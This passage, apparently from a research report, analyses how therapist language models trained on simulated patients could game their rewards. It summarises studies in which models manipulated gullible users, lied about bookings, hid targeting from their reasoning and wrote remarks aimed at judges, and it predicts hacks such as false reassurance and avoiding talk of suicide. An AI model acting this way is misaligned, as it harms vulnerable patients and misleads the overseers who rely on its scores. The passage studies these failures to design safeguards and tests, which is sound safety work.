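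Researchers could test those assumptions against the prevention trials. They could simulate patients like those in the safety-planning trials, give half of them a safety plan, and see whether suicidal behaviour falls by about 43% while suicidal thoughts hardly change. They could do the same with dialectical behaviour therapy, which should reduce self-harm, but not hopelessness, more than usual care does. The language model's training data may include reports of these trials, so researchers would also need to test the simulation against results published after the model was trained.

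## How a model can score well without helping

Training a therapist model on a simulator is a search for behavior that the simulator scores highly. Some of that behavior will help real patients. The rest scores well only because the simulator is wrong about its effect on patients, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Why optimisation magnifies error

The simulated reward for a conversation can be written as

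S = B + E

- S is the reward that the trainer sees.
- B is the benefit that a real patient would get from the same conversation.
- E is the simulator's error, which is positive when the simulator is too generous.

A conversation can score highest in its group because B is high, E is high, or both. Selecting the highest-scoring conversations therefore selects for large errors as well as large benefits.

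Suppose B and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of eight rollouts then scores about 2.0 on average, half of it from benefit and half from error. If the standard deviation of E is two points instead, the highest score averages about 3.2, and only 0.6 of that is benefit.

The winning rollout is still better than average for the patient, so this alone doesn't make training fail. Random errors also tend to cancel over thousands of rollouts, because a phrase that scored well by luck once probably won't do so again, but consistent errors remain after training.

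Suppose 1 rollout in 100 contains a phrase that always lowers a simulated patient's hopelessness score from 4 to 1 but does nothing for real people. About 8% of groups of eight rollouts will include the phrase, and GRPO will usually give the rollout containing it the highest advantage in its group, so the phrase becomes more common. By the time it appears in 5% of rollouts, a third of groups include it. Once every rollout has it, it no longer affects the advantages, and nothing pushes the model to drop it.

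### How small errors add up over a conversation

The simulation lemma, from reinforcement learning theory, gives a limit on how wrong a simulator can be. It starts from the total variation distance between real and simulated patients. For a patient's next reply, this is the largest gap, across all possible descriptions of the reply, between the probability that a real patient's reply fits the description and the probability that a simulated patient's does. If the distance is 2%, and 30% of real patients would change the subject at this point, then between 28% and 32% of simulated patients would.

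A distance of 2% also means that one can pair a real patient with a simulated one so that they give the same reply 98% of the time. As long as their replies match, the therapist model sees the same conversation in both cases and has no reason to act differently. The chance that the replies still match after 20 turns is at least 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The two conversations can only end differently in the remaining cases, so the chance of any outcome, such as the patient walking out, can differ by up to

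1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

| Patient replies | Largest possible difference in the chance of an outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 48 (one full session in the audit) | 62% |
| 192 (four full sessions) | 98% |

A simulator that is off by 2% per turn therefore gives almost no guarantee that its outcomes over a full course of treatment will be close to real ones. Keeping the difference below one percentage point over 192 turns would require an error of about 0.005% per turn. Even a one-point difference would be far too large for suicide, where the real monthly risk may be a few hundredths of a percent. The simulated week after each session adds further errors.

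These are worst cases. In most conversations the errors will partly cancel, so the real difference will be much smaller. But a policy gets more reward if it finds messages for which the errors all point the same way, so training pushes it towards the worst case.

The 2% figure is also optimistic. The distance between a language model and real people would be close to 100% if it were measured on exact wording. The bound is useful only if one can ignore differences in wording that affect neither the therapist's next message nor the outcome.

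The 2% must also hold for the conversations that the trained model produces, and those change during training. Suppose that simulated patients respond exactly like real ones to 98 of every 100 messages that an ordinary counsellor sends, and completely wrongly to the other two. The average distance is 2%. If one of those two messages wrongly produces a large fall in hopelessness, training will make the model send it often. The average distance then rises far above 2%, although the simulator hasn't changed. Validating the simulator only before training would miss this rise.

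### A simulated customer who was too predictable

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw something similar outside therapy in *LOGIGEN*. They train models to handle requests such as booking a business trip or returning a purchase, with another language model playing the customer. A program compares the company's final database with the correct version, so the model can't earn the reward just by sounding helpful.

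In one experiment, researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, changing only the customer's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. The customer's replies are nearly deterministic at 0.1 and vary at 1.0. The model that trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and earned them sooner.

Zeng and colleagues then tested both models with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, as the customer. On retail tasks, the model from the predictable setting peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then got sharply worse, even though its training reward stayed high. The other model held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. When DeepSeek played the customer in testing as well as in training, the decline didn't appear, so a developer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed it.

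Zeng and colleagues think the first model had learned to exploit DeepSeek's habits, perhaps by phrasing questions so that the customer gave away extra hints. The scores fit this explanation but don't show which phrases the model used. Because GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, the experiment shows that the model's performance didn't carry over to another simulated customer, but not whether it would carry over to real ones.

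The result is still worrying for the therapy proposal, in which a simulated patient would supply both the conversation and the score. The simulated customer supplied only the conversation, and the score came from a database check, which is about as hard to fake as a reward can be. Even so, the model could apparently exploit the conversation.

### Predicted hacks for a hopelessness reward

The hacks below are predictions based on how Steenstra and colleagues' simulator works and on the illustrative reward formula. Nobody has reported any of them in a model trained on that reward.

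The therapist model could learn wording that lowers the hopelessness score without helping the patient. The score might fall simply because the therapist model's reply includes a remark that the patient sounds more hopeful than last week. Or every session could end with a request for the patient to name something they look forward to. A real patient might answer out of politeness and feel no different. The simulated patient's answer goes into the transcript, which a language model reads before it writes the following week and updates the scores again. One answer that reflects no real improvement could therefore keep the score down long after the session.

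A therapist model might also score better by avoiding the subject of suicide. The language model that picks the adverse outcomes may be more likely to write a suicide into the story if the characters have been discussing suicide. A therapist model that changed the subject to sleep or work whenever the conversation became dark could then reduce simulated suicides while the real risk stayed the same or rose. The count of crises during sessions wouldn't detect this either, because a patient who never gets the chance to mention a plan isn't counted as being in crisis.

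False reassurance is probably the easiest hack to learn, because promising a better future is the quickest way to make a patient less hopeless. The therapist model might tell a patient that his wife will come back once he has been sober for a while. His hopelessness score would fall at once, and the simulation may end before he finds out whether the promise comes true. Simulated patients that are too compliant would make this hack even easier to learn.

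Fostering dependence would take longer. A patient who depends on the sessions may feel less hopeless and less alone while they continue. Steenstra and colleagues mention dependency on therapy as a common adverse effect of human treatment, but it isn't one of their ten adverse outcomes, and none of the ten inner states measures it. If the patient withdrew from friends, the simulator could record worsening relationships, but the illustrative reward would penalize that no more heavily than a week of increased shame. The simulation would end too early to record a collapse a month after the sessions stopped.

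A model's reward can also rise when difficult patients leave early, because fewer harms are recorded for them. The first few messages often reveal that a patient is hostile or severely ill, so a model could learn to drive away the patients least likely to improve by being slightly colder to them.

Some sensible-looking fixes would create new hacks. For example, the simulator records what patients blame for each harm, so a trainer might count only the harms that patients blame on the therapist. The model could then raise its score by convincing patients that their relapses were their own fault.

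Reassurance, hollow wording and changing the subject seem the most likely of these to appear, because each can raise the score within a single message. Random variation would produce them early in training, and they would be rewarded almost immediately. Building dependence requires consistent behavior across many messages and several sessions, which is harder for a model to learn with current training methods.

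### Learning which users to harm

The best evidence from a therapy-like setting comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, to get good ratings from simulated users.

In the therapy setting, a user describes a problem from one of 12 areas, such as drinking, gambling or violence, and the model replies once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds and opening messages. A copy of the Llama model then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Training treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. After each round of training, the new model held new conversations.

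At first, every simulated user gave high ratings to replies that supported what they wanted to do. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In one transcript, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considers selling medication from the pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and gives advice on hiding it.

Williams and colleagues recognised that many real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, so they made only some of the simulated users "gameable". These users had profiles implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings for such encouragement, but the other users did not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

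The model could also target users based on clues less obvious than gullibility. In a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, their profiles differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to target the users who liked red, faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones. In another version, the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

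Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both worked less well than they expected. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. These tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since the model trained in the therapy setting with 2% gameable users scored the same on them as it had before training.

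The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the therapy setting, the conversations that passed the filter were mostly borderline cases, and the model still learned harmful behavior from them.

The filter backfired in another setting, where the model tries to book tickets and the booking system fails. Without the filter, the model learned to lie that the booking had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Penalising false reassurance in a therapist model could similarly produce subtler false reassurance.

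Williams and colleagues deliberately gave their simulated users the flaw. The experiment shows that training can find a rare flaw, but it doesn't measure how often simulators have one. No real users took part, although Williams and colleagues point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who rated them. The therapy conversations lasted only one exchange. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was unstable and the models became no more harmful than in the short conversations. It is still unknown whether a better algorithm would teach manipulation over several sessions.

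An outcome reward should be harder to exploit in this way. A simulated patient whom the model encourages to drink will probably relapse the following week, which lowers the reward. But a model could still learn to target particular patients. Steenstra and colleagues' simulator has 15 patients. If it responded wrongly for only one of them, the average results could still look good, but that patient would be nearly 7% of the profiles, more than three times the share that was enough here.

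Later work suggests that reading a model's reasoning may not reveal this kind of targeting. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) built a similar test in which users ask whether a delusional idea is true, such as that the new streetlights are watching them. Summaries of past chats show whether the user trusts AI or is sceptical of it. The reward favours agreeing with trusting users and giving sceptical ones sensible answers.

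Biddulph and Carroll trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer and larger model that writes out its reasoning before it replies. It learned to agree with many of the trusting users, but its reasoning rarely mentioned why it treated them differently from other users. When Williams and colleagues had their model write out its reasoning, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A clinician who checked a therapist model's reasoning could therefore find no mention of the strategy, or find a caring explanation for it.

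### Writing for the judge

The language model that plays the patient also produces the scores, so it is a judge. In other projects, models in training learned to address their judges directly.

*ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models to imitate ordinary people rather than clinicians. In one task, the model role-played social situations, and a judge model scored several qualities, including the relationship between the characters. The model began to insert remarks into the dialogue, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect, instead of handling the situation better.

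Zhou and colleagues detected this behaviour at a rate of roughly 20% to 25%. They then used a language model to spot such remarks and penalised them, and the detected rate fell to almost zero. This is encouraging, but a model can also lower the detected rate by making remarks that the detector misses.

In other tasks, the judge subtracted points for each mistake it found. The model learned to give short replies such as "I'm fine", which leave little room for mistakes. The illustrative reward for therapy has a similar weakness because it subtracts points for each simulated harm. A therapist model that said little beyond pleasantries might lose fewer points because the language model would be less likely to simulate a bad week for the patient.

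Zhou and colleagues fixed the problem by scoring replies against a rubric and, in one group of tasks, also rewarding similarity to what real people had written. A trainer who simulates a patient's following week has no such real data to compare it with.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to write the human side of a conversation, with a small Qwen model as the judge. The models learned to raise their scores by writing very long replies, asking needless questions and repeatedly reaffirming what the other person had said. Filters and a reward for suitable length prevented some of this but led to other hacks. All of these hacks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a much stronger judge that was not used in training.

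Habits like these would be hard to spot in therapy, where asking questions and reflecting back what a patient says are normal techniques. TherapyGym found that jargon and longer messages did not raise its judge's scores. But it tested only those two tricks, while a model in training produces thousands of variations and is reinforced for any that score well.

### Learning to please the grader

A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Training scores alone can't reveal the habit, because a reward-seeking model and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

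Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task where they had to choose between finishing it and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

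The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership, though the trend's strength varied between tests.

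Training a model to cheat may make it shift further towards a grader's supposed preferences. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with a version that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

These tests covered coding and honesty, and Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can be reward-seeking in one context but not in another. A therapist model might never become reward-seeking, particularly if it also had safety training. If it did, good results with simulated patients would be poor evidence of how it would treat real ones, because no grader would be scoring its work with real patients.

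The model might also learn to recognise simulated patients. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a capable model can recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test and respond with what the evaluator seems to want. A simulated patient who keeps using elaborate metaphors about flooded mines could reveal the simulation just as easily.

### The missing measurement

Two literature searches in December 2026 found no experiment that measured reward hacking against a simulated hopelessness score, which is unsurprising because nobody seems to have published a model trained on one. We therefore don't know which of the predicted hacks would appear or how much training would produce them.

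Researchers could test this without involving real patients by planting a flaw, as Williams and colleagues did. They could alter one of the 15 simulated patients so that its hopelessness falls whenever the therapist promises recovery, and train a model on the hopelessness score. They could then count the updates before the model starts making such promises, and check whether it also makes them to the other 14 patients.

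A second run, with no planted flaw, would test whether the model exploits the simulator's own errors. Clinicians would rate transcripts from different stages of training without seeing the hopelessness scores. If simulated hopelessness kept falling while the clinicians' ratings got worse, the model would probably be exploiting the simulator.

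## Safeguards and tests before use with patients

A developer who trained a therapist model on simulated outcomes could make reward hacking harder during training, test for it afterwards, and limit the harm from any that remained. Nobody seems to have tried these defences on such a model, so the evidence for them comes from related work.

### Defences during training

If one language model plays every patient, the therapist model can learn that model's habits. Using several models makes this harder, because a phrase that works on one may not work on another. The booking model that trained with a less predictable simulated customer performed better with a new one, which indirectly supports using several models. Simulated users also differ noticeably depending on the model playing them. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians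 rate how realistically simulated users wrote. Users played by Google's Gemini 3 averaged 3.21 out of 5, and those played by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 2.52.

Averaging the reward over several simulators is not enough, because a trick that works very well on half of them can still earn the highest average. The trainer could have four language models separately estimate, from the same transcript, how much the patient's hopelessness fell, and then subtract the standard deviation of their estimates from the average. The numbers below are hypothetical.

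| Conversation | Four estimates of the fall | Average | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to most patients | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1.25 | 0.82 |
| Exploits two of the models | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 0.00 |

This penalty addresses errors peculiar to one simulator, but not errors that all of them share, which can arise because language models learn from much the same text. If all four models predict that a false promise will make a patient hopeful for weeks, their predictions will match and the penalty will be close to zero. The penalty also counts against conversations whose effect really is uncertain, such as those in which the therapist asks a guarded patient about suicide, so a large penalty could make the therapist model bland.

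Another defence is to limit how far the policy moves from the model it started as. The trainer then maximises

average R(τ) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

- π_θ and R(τ) are the policy and the reward for a rollout, as before, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over conversations that the policy produces, of log(π_θ / π_ref), so it is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours messages the starting model would rarely have sent.
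- β sets how much each unit of drift costs.

In the previous section's example, a phrase that appears in 1 rollout in 100 wrongly lowers hopelessness by 3 points and eventually spreads to every rollout. With a KL penalty of weight β, and if nothing else affects the reward, the best policy multiplies the odds of using the phrase by e^(3/β). The phrase then appears in over 99% of rollouts if β is 0.3, about 17% if β is 1, and under 3% if β is 3.

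The penalty for drifting from the starting model slows all learning, good and bad. It would hold back a question that really lowered hopelessness by 3 points exactly as much as an equally rare question that only appeared to. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. For a given amount of drift, models trained with it were no better than models trained without it. The penalty is still useful because it keeps the trained model close to one whose behaviour developers already know, but it also preserves that model's faults, including any tendency to flatter.

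Safety rules can also act as constraints. The trainer might require the policy to ask directly about suicide in at least 95% of conversations where the patient shows signs of risk, and raise the penalty for omissions until it does. A rule about conduct is easier to train on than a limit on simulated suicides because failures to follow it are common. In Bentley and colleagues' study, a judge model rated three general-purpose chatbots as having failed to clarify the user's risk in half of 90 conversations. If each rollout had a 50% chance of failing, over 99% of groups of eight would contain both failures and successes for GRPO to compare. By contrast, about three-quarters of such groups contain no simulated suicide.

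In TherapyGym, even a small safety penalty reduced failures, which suggests that rules like this can work. The most obvious way for a model to exploit the rule is to ask about suicide in every other message. The rule therefore needs to be paired with a penalty for needless repetition, and somebody has to read transcripts to see how the two affect the model's behavior.

### Tests with unfamiliar patients and judges

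After training, the developer should test the model with simulators and judges that played no part in it. This checks for overfitting, where the model does well only with the simulated patients and judges used in training. The booking model's decline appeared only when another company's model played the customer. A new judge can also confirm a result. Schmidgall and colleagues trained the psychiatric intake model with a Gemini judge, then had an OpenAI model rescore 127 simulated interviews. The trained model kept its overall advantage.

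Agreement between two judge models is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can make the same mistake. Testing with people playing the patients is a better check. When psychiatrists also scored these conversations, the apparent benefit of the psychiatric training was about a third as large as in full simulation. But this test covers only how the model conducts a conversation, not what happens to the patient afterwards.

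Clinicians should also read transcripts, starting with those that earned the highest rewards. Suppose 10 of 10,000 simulated sessions contain a hack. A random sample of 100 sessions has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. If the hack raises those sessions' rewards into the top 1%, the 100 highest-scoring sessions will include all ten.

The reviewers shouldn't know the scores, and the transcripts they read should include some ordinary sessions, or they will read every transcript as suspicious. More than one clinician should read each transcript. In Bentley and colleagues' study, experienced clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of their ratings, and the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst.

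### VERA-MH, an automated suicide-safety test

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Spring Health, an American mental health company, developed it. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe the current version, which has three steps:

1. A language model plays 100 users, one at a time, from written profiles. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. Each user has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns each.
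2. A judge model reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions about it, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures.
3. A program adds up the ratings on five dimensions: detecting possible risk, confirming it with clear questions, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and keeping to the limits of what an AI should do.

Each dimension gets one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The test goes question by question, so a developer can see which failure lowered the chatbot's rating. Clinicians designed it to measure safety only, so a chatbot could do well on it and still be useless as a therapist.

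Bentley and colleagues checked an earlier version with ten user profiles. Six clinicians employed by Spring Health rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Four judge models rated the same conversations. On the agreement scale in the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement among clinicians | 0.77 |
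| Agreement between each judge model and the clinicians' consensus | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Share of the clinicians' "high potential for harm" ratings that the judge also gave | 77% to 85% |
| Realism of the users' overall presentation (1 to 5) | 3.43 |
| Realism of how the users wrote (1 to 5) | 2.89 |
| Ratings in which a user was as open about risk as the profile intended | 36.5% |

The agreement is good, and far better than the near-chance agreement DistressBench's clinicians reached when labelling safety turn by turn. The judges agree with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agree with one another. But the judges miss 15% to 23% of the behaviour the clinicians considered most dangerous.

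The simulated users are the weaker half of the test. When clinicians disagreed with a user's intended level of risk, they nearly always rated it lower than the profile specified. Users' openness matched the profile only about a third of the time, so a tester can't be sure how many guarded users, who are the hardest to help, the test includes. Bentley and colleagues call for outside validation of newer versions, which would also answer the objection that the company's own staff supplied the clinical standard.

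### When the test becomes a target

Belli and colleagues report that running VERA-MH on one chatbot costs roughly $220, or about $1.10 per conversation. At that price, 20,000 training conversations would cost about $22,000, which is very little for a company that trains language models. Any developer whose model scores badly will be tempted to use the test as a training reward.

Training a chatbot on the judge's ratings would raise its scores but make them less informative. Each conversation is new, so the chatbot can't memorise the answers, but the 100 profiles and the judge's questions are public, and the profiles don't change. A model could learn to do well on several of the questions by mentioning a crisis line and adding a reminder that it is an AI, even if a distressed person would not read the reply to the end. The judge's errors also matter more in training. If the judge misses a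 fifth of dangerous replies, an ordinary chatbot's score will be slightly too high, but a model trained on the judge's ratings will be rewarded for the dangerous replies the judge misses.

Belli and colleagues acknowledge that companies may tune models to the test or report only their best runs. Even without deliberate tuning, the test may stop distinguishing good models from better ones. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports early scores already close to the maximum, though the judge at that stage was more lenient than clinicians.

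Steenstra and colleagues warned of "learning to the test" with their own simulator. They also worry that companies could misuse the results, for example by citing a good automated score in advertising or in court as proof that a product is safe. They say clinicians must therefore review the patterns behind the scores. The risk of learning to the test also complicates their proposal to use the simulator for training, because the same simulator can't easily be used both to train a model and to test it. A developer who trains a model on the 15 simulated drinkers needs to test it on different simulated patients, preferably from a different simulator, to find out whether the training worked.

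An independent body can keep a second set of patient profiles secret to check whether a model has overfitted to the public set. If an ordinary chatbot scores about the same on both sets, they are about equally hard. If a newly trained model then scores 95% on the public set and 75% on the secret one, the 20-point gap is a fair estimate of how much overfitting has raised its public score. Scores on the secret set will also become unreliable if developers can submit new versions every week and keep whichever scores best.

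Outside testers also need to know what a model was trained on, and companies have disclosed this unevenly. Google DeepMind published the full reward for its psychiatric intake model. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4o's reward included user ratings only after the update had gone wrong. Dartmouth College's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a training set that researchers wrote from established therapy practice for Therabot, the college's therapy chatbot. None of these disclosures describes a reward based on what happens to a patient, simulated or real.

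### What a filter cannot catch

Many chatbots have a filter, a separate program that reads each reply before the user sees it and blocks anything dangerous. A filter does not catch omissions. Suppose a patient mentions that he has given his dog to his sister because he "won't be needing the company", and the therapist model answers that this must have been a hard decision and asks how the dog is settling in. The reply contains nothing to block, but a good clinician would have asked whether he was thinking of killing himself.

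Omissions like this are common. Schmidgall and colleagues' trained model left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of its simulated psychiatric interviews.

A program that follows the whole conversation can keep a list of required checks, such as current suicidal thoughts, earlier attempts and whether the patient is safe tonight, and mark each one off when the therapist model has asked and the patient has answered. If a check is still open after a set number of messages, or when either side tries to end the session, the program inserts the question in clinician-approved wording. This doesn't depend on the therapist model detecting risk, so it also covers cases where training has taught the model to avoid the subject.

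Required checks guarantee that someone asks the question, but a patient can falsely answer "no". A guarded patient may well do so when asked abruptly from a checklist, and may feel less like talking afterwards. Whether the patient tells the truth still depends on how well the rest of the conversation has gone.

### Live monitoring and handover to a person

Somebody has to act on the answers, and in small trials staff can. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants set off an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required contacting the participant. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a student programme in which therapists could watch the exchanges, and any mention of self-harm went to a person for immediate follow-up.

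This is much harder for a product with a huge number of users. If a trained person spent ten minutes a week on each of the roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users who express suicidal plans or intent, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 people working full time. A specialised therapy service would have far fewer users, but probably a larger share of them in crisis.

Automated detection can also fail. A consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), an app company's page of published test results. A patient who conceals a crisis may set off no alert, which is another reason to require the questions.

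Steenstra and colleagues want regulators to require that the system connect patients to a person when the model detects a crisis, because the chatbots in their audit often recognised a risk without following through. That connection needs its own test, since VERA-MH scores only the chatbot's text. A tester would have to send staged crises through the live system and record how long a person takes to answer, whether that person can see what the patient has already said, and how many callers give up while waiting.

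### Supervised pilots and randomised trials

Once a model has passed these tests, it should first be used with a small number of closely monitored patients who are not at high risk of suicide. This pilot tests whether the alerts, staff and handover work with real people, who behave less predictably than simulated patients. It also gives the first direct comparison between the simulator's predictions and real outcomes, but it can't show that the model works.

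The developer should decide before the pilot what will count as harm. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found that only two of the studies it covered reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined what an adverse event is for a chatbot. The ten adverse outcomes in Steenstra and colleagues' simulator, plus dependence on the chatbot, would be a reasonable starting list.

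A randomised trial comes next, and the best-known example is Therabot's. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025) compared the chatbot with a waiting list in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The 106 people in the chatbot group got daily prompts to use it for four weeks and could keep using it for another four. Their symptoms fell significantly more than those of the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks. According to Dartmouth, their average reduction was 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about body image and weight.

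Those percentages compare people with themselves before treatment, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. A waiting list also doesn't control for the effects of attention or of expecting to feel better. Heinz and colleagues call for trials against an active alternative and against human therapy of similar length.

During the trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate replies, including medical advice. The corrections amount to about one for every eight people in the chatbot group, or one for every 2,000 messages, since participants sent an average of 260 each. Michael Heinz, the first author, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The trial tested a chatbot supervised by a clinical team, so its results don't apply to the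 same chatbot without supervision.

Newer trials make the choice of comparison look even more important. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot built for solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to assessments alone. Depression fell significantly more in both chatbot groups than in the assessment-only group. The therapy chatbot did slightly better than ChatGPT, but the difference could be due to chance. Without the ChatGPT group, readers would have credited the improvement to the therapy chatbot's special design.

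For the same reason, a test has to compare a model trained on simulated patients with the same model before that training. Only this comparison shows whether the model learned anything useful from the simulated outcomes. A third group with human therapists would supply the baseline that Steenstra and colleagues' audit lacked. Such comparisons are feasible. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports a trial in which distressed university students had lower anxiety scores after 12 weeks with a conversational AI than after face-to-face group therapy.

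A trial of a few hundred people can reveal common harms but not rare ones. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, 37.0% of the 322 people using an AI therapy app reported an adverse event, compared with 38.3% of the 209 in the control group, and no event met the standard definition of serious. But with only 322 people using the app, the true rate of serious events could still be as high as 0.9%, or 9,000 people in a service with a million users.

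### How large a trial of suicide attempts would have to be

Symptom scores alone can't settle whether a model prevents suicidal behaviour, since hopelessness is an unproven surrogate. The direct test is to count attempts. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each of two groups is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

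where p₁ is the share who attempt suicide during the trial without the new model and p₂ is the share who do so with it.

The answer depends heavily on who takes part. Belli and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.2 million suicide attempts in the United States in 2024. If each attempt was by a different person, that is roughly 0.65% of a population of about 340 million. Among the German inpatients in Forkmann and colleagues' study, the rate was about 25% a year. The 5% in the table is an assumed rate for a group between these two. All three rows assume that everyone is followed for a year.

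| Attempts per year without the model | Total participants if the model halves attempts | Total participants if it prevents a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65% (general population) | 14,400 | 67,200 |
| 5% (assumed moderate risk) | 1,800 | 8,400 |
| 25% (recent attempt or severe suicidal thoughts) | 300 | 1,400 |

Preventing a quarter of attempts would be a good result for a chatbot, given that safety planning with a clinician is associated with about 43% less suicidal behaviour. If a fifth of participants drop out, each total number of participants has to rise by a quarter. The Therabot trial had 210 participants and lasted eight weeks. At the general population's rate, the expected number of suicide attempts during the trial would have been about 0.2. Participants with depression would have been at higher risk, but the trial still had no realistic chance of detecting an effect on attempts.

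Suicide deaths are too rare to be a practical trial outcome. The United States had more than 48,000 suicides in 2024, or about 0.014% of the population. A trial in the general population would need to follow around 670,000 people for a year to detect a halving of the suicide rate.

The smallest trials are thus possible only with the patients whom a bad model could hurt most. It would be wrong to start with these patients, but developers can't claim that a model prevents suicide if it has never been tested with them. It would be sensible to start with low-risk patients and measure symptom scores, then move to moderate-risk patients with suicide attempts as a main outcome, and finally include people who have recently attempted suicide, but only alongside their ordinary care. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial early.

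A company with millions of users could reach 67,200 participants quickly by randomly assigning consenting users to the old or new version of its model. Finding out who attempted suicide would be harder. Users in the worst trouble may be the least likely to answer a follow-up survey, so the company would need permission to check medical records.

### Regulators and state laws

No American regulator has yet specified what evidence it requires for a therapy chatbot. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software as a medical device when its maker intends it to treat a condition. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) checked the agency's list of AI-enabled devices in late September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among its 1,614 entries. The FDA has cleared some narrower treatment software that does not hold open conversations, including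 a product for symptoms of schizophrenia in July 2026.

An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally. The paper sets no rules but asks for comments on how to assess risk, what to require before sale and how to monitor products afterwards. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the agency had received hundreds of comments.

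The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's framework as rating each device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A chatbot that treats suicidal patients on its own would presumably rate near the top on both. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

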